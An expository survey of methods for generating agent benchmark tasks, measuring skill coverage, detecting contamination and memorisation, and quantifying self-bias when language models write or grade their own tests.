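*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) drew its list of skills from actual practice, starting with 6,510 data science solutions from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. A language model split them into 29,602 descriptions of single steps. The researchers grouped similar descriptions, had a language model divide and name the groups, and repeated this until the number of groups was manageable. Experts then reviewed the list, leaving 433 skills, such as handling missing data and aligning time series. The list is much broader than one made by hand, but people probably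 ask on Stack Overflow about what they find difficult, which may differ from what they do most.

The benchmark has 344 tasks, 102 of them from real work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Experts had collected 600 such tasks, many of them variations on the same pattern. Sun and colleagues reduced them with a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the task that adds the most skills not yet covered. For a fixed number of tasks, this method always covers at least 63% as many skills as the best possible selection. But no selection can add skills that the original tasks lack, and the real tasks cover only 155 of the 433 skills.

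A language model helped to write the other 242 tasks, using public datasets from ten further fields, including healthcare and tourism. To choose realistic combinations of skills, the researchers built a graph whose points are skills and whose links connect skills that people used one after the other. Each point and link is weighted by how often it occurs in real solutions. The sampling program starts with a skill that usually comes early in a solution, then follows links at random, favouring the heavier ones. A typical path might go from reading a file to filling in missing values to merging two tables.

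To stop common skills from dominating, the program divides the weight of each skill and link by one plus the number of times it has already sampled it. Leaving out the graph, the probability of drawing skill $i$ is then

$$p_i \propto \frac{f_i}{1 + c_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the skill's frequency in real solutions. If all frequencies are equal, this is the rule from the three-skill example. If they differ, each skill's count ends up roughly proportional to the square root of its frequency, because a rising count slows its own growth. A skill that is 100 times as common in real work would appear about ten times as often in the benchmark. This is a reasonable compromise between realism and balance. Applying the same penalty to links also discourages repeated pairs of skills, which a rule for single skills does not.

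Sampling does not guarantee coverage here either, because the language model adds the chosen skills to a plan one by one and drops any that it repeatedly fails to fit in. Eight experts then corrected the tasks and wrote the solutions and scoring programs. This took 960 hours, or about four hours per generated task, so Sun and colleagues would need a lot more expert work to replace the whole set after a leak. The language model also received existing tasks and solutions as examples, which may make its tasks more realistic but also closer to published material.

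AgenticDataBench covers 433 skills, so even large tasks provide little evidence about each one. The average task uses 23.5 skills, which gives an average of about 19 uses per skill across the benchmark, slightly below the minimum LifelongAgentBench sets for each SQL skill. Sun and colleagues leave out skills with fewer than three uses when they calculate scores, and their ranking of the hardest skills gives more weight to frequent ones. A skill with three uses gets a weight of 7%, and one with 40 uses gets 63%. The scores themselves remain uncertain despite this weighting.

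Sun and colleagues also try to determine which skill caused a failure. A language model compares the agent's solution with the reference and scores each skill separately, so an error in merging tables need not lower the score for reading files. By this measure, agents were weakest at aligning and merging data, making histograms, and cleaning text. The researchers cite the broad agreement between skill and task scores as support for the method, but they had told the model to align the two, so some agreement was inevitable. Having experts diagnose a sample of failures without seeing the model's scores would be a better check.

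### Measuring how even the coverage is

Benchmark makers can also take their list of skills from an existing description of a field. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used five textbooks on machine learning and finance. Each major part of a book became an area and each chapter became a competency, and an expert resolved the overlaps between books. Language models then wrote 1,854 multiple-choice questions from 84 chapters, at a cost of $515. The method covers knowledge and reasoning but not action, so a model that answers a question about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out with tools.

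To measure how evenly the questions cover the competencies, Islam and colleagues use normalised entropy. If $q_i$ is the share of questions on competency $i$ and there are $N$ competencies, it is

$$\frac{-\sum_i q_i \log q_i}{\log N}$$

The result is 1 if every competency has the same number of questions and 0 if all the questions test one competency. With four competencies, 25 questions on each give 1, while a split of 97, 1, 1 and 1 gives 0.12. Islam and colleagues' three benchmarks score between 0.96 and 0.997, compared with 0.60 to 0.84 for older benchmarks in the same fields.

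The comparison favours the new benchmarks because the competencies come from the same textbooks as their questions. A benchmark based on other books could be just as broad but look uneven on this list. Size also limits coverage. One of the older benchmarks contributed only 21 machine learning questions, so it could cover at most 21 competencies.

Entropy can also be high when a skill is missing entirely. If 21 of 22 skills appear equally often and the last never appears, normalised entropy is still 0.985. A minimum-coverage threshold would catch the missing skill, but it would accept a set in which one skill appears 20 times as often as another. It therefore makes sense to report both entropy and minimum coverage, preferably with the count for each skill.

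Detailed scores can be imprecise even when the questions cover every chapter evenly. Islam and colleagues' benchmarks have about 22 questions per chapter, so if a model answers half of them correctly, its score has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The researchers found that models often rank differently on single competencies than they do overall, and conclude that the overall score hides real differences. Some of these differences may well be real, but with so few questions, chance would produce different rankings even if the models' true ranking were the same on every competency. Scores for whole areas, which combine several chapters, are more reliable.

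Islam and colleagues also tested for leakage and found fewer signs of it than in older benchmarks. They attribute this to the newly written questions, not to the coverage. As one precaution, they removed the textbooks' exercises before generation so that the generator could not copy them.

### Whether agents use the skills that a task lists

Thresholds and entropy are based on the skills that a task lists, but an agent may not need all of those skills, as with the column aliases in LifelongAgentBench. Another task there asks for the delivery routes that are longer than average but shorter than the longest, and lists multiple subqueries among its skills. An agent can do it without subqueries by querying the average and the maximum first, then writing both numbers into a second query. One operating-system task, which involves deleting two files and any empty directories, lists `echo`, `exit`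 and `ls` but requires none of them.

In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) propose a measure based on what agents actually do. They applied it to SkillsBench, which uses "skill" differently, to mean a document of instructions that an agent can consult, such as a guide to working with spreadsheets. A language model and human reviewers turned 202 of these documents into 4,283 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. One rule requires an agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet.

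A rule counts as covered if its condition arises during the run, whether or not the agent follows it. For example, a rule might require the agent to enter calculated values in a spreadsheet as formulas. The agent passes if it writes a formula and fails if it calculates the value in Python and pastes in the number, but the rule is covered either way. If the agent never adds a calculated value, the rule is not covered, and the run provides no evidence about it.

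Tan and colleagues tested five combinations of agent software and language model on 87 tasks, with three runs per task. On average, the runs covered only 39% to 46% of the rules. More successful agents did not necessarily cover more rules. The agent with the lowest success rate, 33%, covered 44% of them, while one with a success rate of 53% covered 39%.

Within each combination, successful runs covered more (50% to 61%) than unsuccessful ones (42% to 48%). These figures do not quite fit the overall averages, because the lowest average, 39%, is below both ranges. The researchers probably averaged the two sets of results differently.

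A language model judged from the record of each run whether a rule was covered. It agreed with human reviewers on 89% of 359 sampled cases, while two humans agreed with each other 98% of the time. Errors of this size could shift the percentages somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain why more than half of the rules were not covered.

Low coverage in a single run is not necessarily a fault in the benchmark. A guide to PDF files may explain how to extract text, merge documents and read metadata, but a sensible task needs only some of this. The tasks together could cover much more than the average run. The combined coverage across all tasks and agents would be a better measure of the whole benchmark, and would also show which rules no run tested.

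Tan and colleagues also revised the documents to emphasise the instructions that agents had ignored. They then ran the failed tasks three more times, and agents succeeded in 16% of attempts on average. Agents sometimes pass a task that they failed before, and Tan and colleagues do not report a success rate for reruns with the original documents, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new emphasis.

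The same approach would be easier with SQL, because a program can detect most clauses in an agent's queries without a language model as judge. Benchmark makers could then count only the tasks in which agents used a skill toward that skill's minimum. If agents used nested subqueries in only 10 of the 20 tasks that list them, the margin of error for that skill would be about 31 points instead of 22.

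Tan and colleagues suggest generating new tasks for any skills that remain uncovered. More tasks of the same kind would not help with skills that agents can avoid. The instruction could require a single query, but the verifier would then have to check the method as well as the result, and it could reject a correct answer reached another way.

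## Generating tasks from tool sequences, subtasks and templates

LifelongAgentBench generates tasks from a list of skills. Other methods start from the sequence of tools an agent must use, from subtasks a model has already carried out, or from a template that a program fills with new values. Each method changes some parts of a task and reuses others, and models can still learn the reused parts from earlier versions of the benchmark.

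### Starting from the tool calls

τ²-Bench tests agents as customer service staff for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records with tools such as `search_direct_flight`. As in LifelongAgentBench's database tasks, the verifier checks the result and not the conversation. In benchmarks like this, people usually invent a situation first and then work out the tool calls it needs, which leads to repetition. The 50 airline tasks contain only 30 different sequences of tools, so an agent that has learned one task may have practised several others.

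TASTE, the method that *A Matter of TASTE* describes, first chooses a tool sequence, then has a language model invent a situation that requires it.

To choose sequences, TASTE uses an n-gram model, a simple statistical model that picks each tool according to the two before it. Google's Gemini-3-Flash judges whether each sampled sequence could solve a realistic request. From these verdicts the program counts how often a tool $t$ followed the same two tools in a plausible sequence ($C^+$) and how often it made a sequence implausible ($C^-$). With the researchers' settings, the probability of choosing $t$ next simplifies to

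$$P(t) \propto \left(\frac{C^+ + 0.1}{C^- + 0.1}\right)^{T}$$

where $T$ is an exponent above 1 that exaggerates the differences. Suppose the agent has just looked up a booking and cancelled it. If sending a compensation certificate came next in 8 plausible sequences and 1 implausible one, the fraction is about 7.4. If changing the cancelled booking came next in 12 implausible sequences and no plausible ones, it is about 0.008. A tool that the program has never tried in this position gets exactly 1, so it still has a chance. After 3,000 attempts, Gemini-3-Flash accepted 86.7% of the sampled airline sequences, compared with 6.7% when the program chose tools at random.

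TASTE then draws 2,000 sequences, groups them into one cluster for each task the benchmark needs, and takes the most central sequence from each cluster. It measures the difference between two sequences by the total weight of the edits needed to turn one into the other. Adding or removing a tool has a weight of 1. Replacing a tool has a weight of 0.33 if the new one does a similar job, 0.66 if both only read data or both change it, and 1 otherwise. Two sequences that differ only in whether they search for direct or one-stop flights are therefore almost the same, and will probably end up in the same cluster.

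Asking a language model for sequences directly gives less variety. In 100 attempts, GPT-6 Luna produced 56 different airline sequences, while TASTE produced 68 and repeated far fewer runs of tools. GPT-6 Luna used the individual tools slightly more evenly, so balance across single skills again did not guarantee varied combinations.

For each chosen sequence, a language model writes the situation, the customer's instructions and the database records. A program runs the reference solution to confirm that it works. A verifier agent then attempts the task with the correct tool calls as hints, in shuffled order and with some details hidden. The researchers tried this check on original τ²-Bench tasks whose faults were already known. It accepted 75% of the valid airline tasks and 83% of the valid retail tasks. In retail, 97% of the tasks it accepted were valid, but only 9 of the 86 tasks were faulty,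 and the figures imply that it accepted two of those nine. The researchers also inspected the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved, where faults were most likely, and found all of them valid.

Generating all 278 tasks cost $725, so the makers could afford to replace them regularly. The situations, the added records and most of the tool sequences are new each time. But the tools, the companies' policies and the underlying database stay the same, so a model trained on τ²-Bench may already have learned when the airline allows a refund.

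### Why Gemini-3-Flash's scores fell

*A Matter of TASTE* reports that Gemini-3-Flash's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 on τ²-Bench to 0.28–0.61 on the new tasks. The 0.28 seems to come from a stricter measure, which requires an agent to solve the same airline task in all three attempts. The model scored 0.68 on that measure on τ²-Bench. On single attempts, its scores fell from 0.72–0.94 to 0.34–0.61, depending on the domain and on which model played the customer.

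Such a drop could come from leakage of the old tasks or from harder new tasks, and TASTE makes its tasks harder on purpose. The average airline solution grew from 2.8 tool calls to 11.4. After a task passes the checks, Gemini-3-Pro also rewrites it so that the customer is vague, gives wrong information or demands something the policy forbids. It adds decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats.

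The researchers tested this rewriting separately with two agents on airline and retail tasks, and success rates fell by 36% to 55%. Gemini-3-Flash's single-attempt scores on the finished benchmark were 32% to 53% lower than on τ²-Bench. The rewriting alone could therefore account for that entire drop, although the two comparisons do not cover the same agents and domains.

The researchers blame saturation, meaning that the old tasks had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and do not claim to have found leakage. A test for leakage would need new tasks as hard as the old ones and a control model whose training ended before τ²-Bench came out. If the control scored equally well on both sets while a newer model did worse on the new tasks, familiarity with the old tasks would be a likely explanation.

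### Chaining subtasks that are easy to generate

A long task is easier to do one step at a time than to plan from a single instruction. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to generate tasks that the generator could not reliably solve if given the whole task at once. Its agents work on the simulated Ubuntu desktop of OSWorld, an existing computer-use benchmark.

GPT-4.1 first receives a screenshot and a randomly chosen description of a user, and proposes a small task that suits this user. It then carries out the task with a second model that controls the mouse and keyboard. A language model checks the screenshots, and if the attempt only partly succeeded, another rewrites the task to match what the agent did. GPT-4.1 then proposes a follow-up task that continues from the current state of the desktop. A chain might consist of finding a museum's opening hours, entering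 them in a spreadsheet and saving it as a PDF. Finally, a model summarises the chain as one instruction that leaves out the individual steps. A task at difficulty level 3 covers the first three subtasks of a chain, and one at level 6 covers six.

Xie and colleagues generated over 6,000 tasks in this way, at $0.60 per trajectory (the recording of an agent's actions from start to finish). Human reviewers judged 91% of a sample of 100 tasks feasible and realistic.

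To test whether chaining helps, the researchers also asked for long tasks in a single step and kept only those that the generator could complete. It completed only 11% of the hardest tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved 48% of those. With chaining, 52% of the attempts at level 6 produced a complete trajectory, and GPT-5.1 solved only 14% of the resulting tasks. Requiring the generator to solve the whole task from one instruction filters out the tasks that are hard for it, which a difficult benchmark needs.

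In the original tests, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 18% of the tasks at level 1 and 4% at levels 5 and 6, while people solved 70% of a sample of 20 tasks at level 6. The researchers later tested GPT-5.1 with Agent S3, software that adds planning and self-checking. The last column shows what would happen if each subtask independently had the success rate of level 1:

| Level | GPT-5.1 with Agent S3 | 62% success per subtask |
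|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% |
| 4 | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 16% | 9% |
| 6 | 14% | 6% |

Overall, the actual scores fall no faster than the repeated risk of failure would predict. The higher levels may therefore mostly measure how reliably an agent completes many ordinary steps, rather than a separate ability to plan. With 50 tasks per level, a score of 14% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The verifier is also a language model, and it accepted 12% of solutions that the researchers had deliberately made slightly wrong. These errors matter most at the top levels, where a few wrongly accepted runs could make up much of the score.

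The chains are new, but the desktop, the applications and most of the single operations are not. The difficulty levels also overlap, because a trajectory for a level 6 task contains the solutions to the five shorter tasks from the same chain. Xie and colleagues intend their method for both training and testing. Anyone who uses it for both should assign each whole chain to one or the other, because splitting the tasks at random would put solutions to some test tasks in the training data.

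### Replaying actions in an unchanged environment

If an environment always starts in the same state, a program can pass the test without observing the environment. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded successful runs of a leading model and wrote a script that blindly repeats their clicks and keystrokes. On the original OSWorld tasks, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On MobileWorld, a phone-use benchmark, the script succeeded 41.5% of the time and the model 32.7%.

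The script can beat its source because it needs only one success to copy. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ and the researchers record $k$ attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If the model solves a task 30% of the time, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one usable recording. In a fully predictable environment, the script will then pass every time.

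D'Oro and colleagues' own benchmark, DigiWorld, prevents this by changing the data, visual theme and starting screen of its 15 simulated phone apps, which gives over 3.2 million combinations. The script succeeded 6.9% of the time on DigiWorld, compared with 45.7% for the model. Varied starting states therefore work against an agent that has memorised exact actions, but a language model can learn a more general procedure than a list of clicks.

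### Templates that a program fills in

In procedural generation, a program creates tasks by keeping the pattern of a task separate from its values. The program draws the values from a random number generator, which starts from a number called a seed. It can recreate a task exactly by reusing the seed, or create a new one by changing it.

DyVal (2023) built reasoning problems from randomly generated graphs, and GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates. According to *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025), GSM-Symbolic found that leading models did significantly worse after small or even meaningless changes to the problems. New values can therefore reveal models that depend too closely on the original wording.

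PhantomWiki generates a fictional world for each test. A program creates people with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, and writes a short article about each person. It then generates questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" and works out the answers using logical rules. It uses no language model, because the one that the researchers tried made factual errors in the articles. A world of 10,000 people takes about 21 seconds to generate.

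Gong and colleagues argue that the number of possible worlds protects the test from memorisation. Even 50 people form 1,225 pairs, each of which may or may not be friends, giving $2^{1225}$ possible patterns of friendship. The questions vary much less, since all those in the experiments came from 50 templates. A model could therefore be trained on every template without seeing the same world twice. Gong and colleagues call the benchmark resistant to contamination but leave testing that claim to future work.

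PARAMETR-Bench (2026) uses templates for longer tasks, in which the agent analyses physics data with Python in an isolated container. These tasks have many intermediate results, so they need detailed grading criteria, and a fixed list would become wrong when the data changed. PARAMETR-Bench therefore uses metarubrics, which are grading criteria with blanks. One is used to check whether the agent found the correct redshift, a measure of how much a galaxy's light has shifted towards red, for a particular galaxy. The program that generates the galaxies also fills in the galaxy's name, the correct redshift and the accepted range, such as 0.02928 to 0.03028 for a redshift of 0.02978. If the data contains three galaxies, the program writes three criteria, and a language model marks each as passed or failed.

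This keeps the criteria consistent with the data but does not make them correct. If the generator calculates redshift wrongly, every criterion will contain the same mistake, and agents that do the physics properly will fail. Someone has to check the generator, for example by solving a few of its tasks with another method.

PARAMETR-Bench describes its resistance to contamination as a design goal that still needs proof, and sets up an experiment to test it. One set of seeds and the data generated from it are public, while a second set is private. If later models score higher on the public set than on the private one, they have probably trained on it. The initial comparison used only four seeds per set, so a clear result would require a large difference or many more seeds.

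The program can also vary the size of a task. *WeightBench* (2026) tests agents on analysing and editing the weights of small neural networks. It regenerates the networks from new seeds and rearranges their internal parts without changing what the networks do, so an agent cannot rely on remembering where a certain neuron was. For harder levels, it increases a chosen quantity exponentially. For example, a task on finding inactive neurons covers 3 layers at the first level and 9 at the second, up to a limit of 24. The larger versions may not be much harder for an agent that already knows a working procedure, because a script that checks 3 layers in a loop can often check 24.

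### When the values change but the procedure does not

A simple database template shows what a model can learn from a set of generated tasks. The agent has to find how much a customer paid in a given month, after refunds. The table lists refunds as positive amounts, with the word "refund" in a separate column, so the agent has to notice this and subtract them. The reference solution is:

`SELECT SUM(CASE WHEN kind = "refund" THEN -amount ELSE amount END) FROM payments WHERE customer_id = 17 AND month = 3;`

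Suppose a model has memorised this query from a leaked task. It then meets a new task from the same template, and later one from a changed template that stores refunds as negative amounts:

| | Leaked task | New values | Changed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and month | 17, March | 42, June | 42, June |
| Payments | 120, 80 | 200, 45, 60 | 200, 45, 60 |
| Refund in the table | 50 | 45 | −45 |
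| Correct total | 150 | 260 | 260 |
| Total from the memorised query | 150 | 260 | 350 |

When only the values change, a model that has memorised the query just has to replace the customer and the month. It gets the right answer without checking how the table stores refunds, which is the difficult part of the task. New values would not reveal this, however many seeds are used. A template that stores refunds as negative numbers does reveal it, because the memorised query still subtracts the refund and so adds it to the total.

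*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this kind of leakage distributional, meaning that the task is new but its pattern is so common in the training data that a model can skip the intended reasoning. The paper suggests testing for it by changing names and numbers, adding irrelevant clauses or regenerating the tasks, and reporting how much the score changes. This would catch a model that depends on the original wording, but could miss one trained on many outputs of the same generator, which would do equally well on both versions. To detect the second kind of model, the changes have to include the parts of the task that determine the procedure, such as how the table records refunds.

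If every task from a template requires subtracting refunds, a model that has learned to always subtract them gets full marks, as does one that has learned to check how the table records them. Checking is the more useful skill because it still works when the template changes and refunds are recorded differently.

### Training on some tasks and testing on new ones

Several experiments show that training on one set of tasks can raise scores on others of the same kind. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on exact copies of MuSR story puzzles also helps on unseen puzzles. When they trained Olmo 3 on regenerated versions of half the puzzles, accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to 86.2%, almost as much as with exact copies. Training on non-duplicate texts on similar topics made almost no difference.

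A more realistic mixture had a smaller effect. The researchers put 500 regenerated puzzles into a set of 10,000 training examples and compared training on this set with training on 10,000 clean examples. For three models, accuracy on unseen puzzles ended up 10 to 11 percentage points higher with the puzzles than without. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse late in training, but the two Qwen models showed a similar gap without such a decline.

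This does not happen with every benchmark. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on altered versions barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that combining several changes made the training puzzles too different from the test. Olmo 3 had already seen about half of the ZebraLogic test, which makes the result harder to interpret.

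*CoEval* (2026), which describes a system for generating tests with language models, measured how much new questions reduce the unfair advantage a model gets from training on public ones. The researchers trained a small model on 200 public science questions until its accuracy on them rose from 62.5% to 100%, a gain of 37.5 points. Its accuracy on 100 new questions of the same kind rose from 53% to 74%, a gain of 21 points. The new questions therefore removed less than half of the original gain. The 21-point gain may come from learning science as well as from practice with the format, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

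*OMEGA* (2025) tested how far such gains extend in mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions, improved results on familiar types of problem, including harder examples. It helped only modestly when a problem combined several learned methods, and hardly at all when it required a new approach. Testing a model on new problems of a familiar type would therefore overstate what it had learned.

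Training on a wider variety of tasks may produce more general gains. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks in which an agent has to develop better machine learning algorithms. When the researchers optimised the agent's prompt on a larger number of generated tasks, the agent did better on new tasks, including ones from fields they had left out. They changed only the prompt, so training the model itself might give different results.

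Given these findings, comparing scores on PARAMETR-Bench's public and private seeds is less informative than it seems. Both sets come from the same templates, so a model that has learned the templates would improve on both. Equal scores could mean either that nothing leaked or that the model has learned the templates. A third set, built from unpublished templates, would help distinguish these cases. If a model scored 80% on the published tasks, 78% on new seeds and 55% on new templates, memorised answers would explain little of its success, but familiarity with the procedures might explain a lot. The new templates would have to be as hard as the published ones, which the benchmark's makers could check by testing a model trained before any of the tasks existed.

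The environment can also act as a template, because an agent may have learned a particular app rather than the task. Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, gave 13 agents the same goals, such as setting an alarm, in different Android apps. The agents succeeded on average 43.6% of the time in the 11 apps of AndroidWorld, an established benchmark, and 31.4% in 41 new apps, where all 13 did worse. Giving the agents a general list of steps closed little of the gap, which suggests that they had more trouble with the unfamiliar screens than with the plan.

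Some of the difference may be unrelated to earlier practice. The researchers made sure that a person could complete every task in every app, but not that the apps were equally easy to use, and success varied widely among the new apps. Replacing the environment also takes much more work than changing a seed. Tran and colleagues had to write a separate verifier for each of their 520 combinations of task and app because each app stores its alarms, notes or messages differently.

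## The advantage a model has on tasks it wrote

A task can be absent from every model's training data and still be easier for the model that wrote it. Suppose a model writes a question about the number of days in 1900 and records 366 as the correct answer because it wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. When that model is later tested on the question, it will probably answer 366 again and be marked correct, while a model that correctly answers 365 will be marked wrong.

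The same error in the model produced both the answer key and the response without any leakage, so the training cutoff makes no difference. A generator may also write more questions on topics that it answers accurately, or word them in a way that it interprets reliably. The resulting advantage is called self-bias.

### Measuring self-bias

A high score on its own test does not show that a model is biased, because it may simply have written easy questions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with others on the same test. In a slightly shorter notation than theirs, let $R(M \mid D)$ be the score of model $M$ on test $D$. Its relative performance is that score divided by the average score of $K$ reference models:

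$$\tilde R(M \mid D) = \frac{R(M \mid D)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(M_k \mid D)}$$

Self-bias is the difference between a model's relative performance on the test it wrote, $D_M$, and on a test written by people, $D_H$:

$$B(M) = \tilde R(M \mid D_M) - \tilde R(M \mid D_H)$$

For example, suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests. If a model scores 72% on its own test and 66% on the human one, its relative performance is 1.2 on the first and 1.1 on the second, so its self-bias is 0.1.

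Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each write a mathematics test and a language understanding test. All seven then took every test. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average score were 60%, a model would gain about 6 percentage points on its own mathematics test and 3.5 on its own language understanding test.

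The human-made tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro, favored some models. ConStat, a statistical method for detecting contamination, found statistically significant evidence of it for two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. A model that has seen the human test scores too high on it, so its self-bias looks too small, while the other models' self-bias looks too large. These errors cancel out in the average because the seven models were also the reference models, so their relative performance on any one test always averages exactly 1. The two averages are therefore more reliable than the figures for single models.

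### Wrong answers, topics and wording

To find out where self-bias comes from, the researchers changed one part of the test at a time:

| Source of bias | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels (answers) | Human questions with the model's answers as the key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
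| Language style | Human questions reworded by the model, with the human answers | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects, not of the measured self-bias. In mathematics the effects add up to 0.137, more than the measured self-bias of 0.103, so they evidently overlap. The figures for question domain also depend on OpenAI's o3-mini, which stood in for human annotators and makes mistakes. But the effect of wrong labels is so much larger than the other two in both subjects that these problems are unlikely to change the order.

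Yuan and colleagues also prove that models, on average, agree more with their own answers than with those of a randomly chosen model. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question. If model $i$ also wrote the answer key, the probability that its response matches the key is $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. Averaged over $T$ models, this exceeds the average over all pairs of key writer and test taker by

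$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\sum_y \bigl(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\bigr)^2 \geq 0$$

Suppose one model answers 366 in 80% of attempts and 365 in the rest, while another does the reverse. Each matches its own key 68% of the time and the other's key 32% of the time. The formula does not include the correct answer, so the model that is usually wrong gains as much as the one that is usually right. The proof covers only the average, so a model unsure of its answer may still match a confident model's key more often than its own.

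### Using several generators to reduce self-bias

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, also called Silencer, has several models write tests and then correct and combine them:

1. **Sharing topics.** Each generator lists attributes that a question could have, such as its topic or the number of reasoning steps. Every generator then sees all the lists and merges the best entries, so it no longer depends only on the topics that it thought of itself.
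2. **Exchanging wording.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. **Checking answers.** All the generators answer the question. The original generator reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the final label.
4. **Pooling the tests.** A program combines questions from all the generators. It starts with equal shares and calculates every model's score on the pooled test. It then gives a larger share to the tests whose scores correlate best with the pooled scores, and repeats this until the shares stop changing.

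In the main mathematics experiment, self-bias started at 0.121. The first three steps reduced it only to 0.100. Pooling the tests in equal shares reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting the shares reduced it further, to 0.014.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from dilution. With three generators, each model writes only a third of the pooled test, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033, and the measured value was 0.031. However, a model outside the pool gets none of this advantage because it wrote none of the questions, and a developer with two models in the pool keeps a larger share of it.

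Checking the answers alone reduced self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111, although wrong labels seemed to cause two thirds of the bias in the table of causes. This is probably because most of the errors remained. o3-mini judged 87.7% of the labels correct before the full procedure and 89.2% after it.

Yuan and colleagues also measured the correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and their scores on human-made ones. Averaged over three subjects and two methods of writing questions, the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833, while self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The procedure used about 30% more tokens. The higher correlation is a good sign, but it should not be perfect if some models have already seen the human-made tests.

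### When the generator also grades the answers

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and ETH Zurich, examines what happens when one model both writes the test and grades it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, four languages with little training data. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations.

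Each model ranked itself first, giving its own translations an average rank between 1.12 and 1.22. The other two models ranked the same translations between 1.46 and 1.78. Xu and colleagues define self-bias here as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative number means that the model favours itself.

To separate writing from grading, the researchers also used an independent translation metric to grade the translations of the generated texts. In another experiment, the models graded translations of texts written by people.

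| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades translations of human texts | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writes and grades | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Grading produced more bias than writing for all three models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because every model favoured itself more when it did both than when it only wrote the texts. However, Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves slightly more when they only graded than when they did both, so the effects do not simply add up. The human texts also differed from the generated ones, so the middle row is harder to compare with the others.

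The bias from writing seems to come partly from repetitive texts. Gemini got stuck in a loop in 22% of the Aymara and Bemba texts the researchers examined. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated it into two clean sentences. But when Gemini translated its own faulty Aymara texts, it kept the repetition 90% of the time, compared with 94% for each of the other models.

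More varied texts reduced this part of the bias. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers selected the 50 most similar to its other texts and the 50 least similar. With the independent metric as grader, the more varied set changed self-bias from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.21 to +0.05 for Claude. Variety does not correct bias in the grading itself. With the models themselves as graders, it reduced Gemini's self-bias (−0.40 to −0.25) but made little difference to Claude's (−0.69 to −0.60) and almost none to GPT-4.1's (−0.28 to −0.27).

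Xu and colleagues expect less self-bias in languages that models know well, because models write more varied text in them. When the models wrote and graded chatbot prompts in English, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, but GPT-4.1's was −0.21, about the same as in Bemba. Most agent benchmarks have English instructions, so repetitive writing is probably a smaller problem for them than errors in the reference solutions.

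### Why running the code does not remove the bias

Model judges also favour related agents. *GAUGE* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges of customer-facing agents. The Claude judge gave higher scores overall, and the gap between the two judges was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others on a seven-point scale. Both judges ranked the agents in much the same order. A verifier that compares database states avoids this bias, but it still depends on a reference solution, which usually comes from the generator.

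Suppose the instruction is to list every customer who spent more than the average customer in March. The table contains six payments:

| Customer | Payments in March | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40, 40 | 80 |
| Ben | 100 | 100 |
| Carla | 30, 30, 30 | 90 |

Customers spent 90 on average, so the correct answer is Ben alone. A generator might instead compare each customer's total with the average payment, which is 45. Its query would run without errors and return all three customers, so the verifier would reject the correct answer. If the generator takes the test itself, it may well misread the instruction in the same way and pass.

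Running the query prevents some of the generator's mistakes, such as adding up the payments wrongly, because the database does the arithmetic. Wrong labels may therefore cause less bias in database tasks than in the mathematics tests, but Yuan and colleagues did not study tasks with executable solutions.

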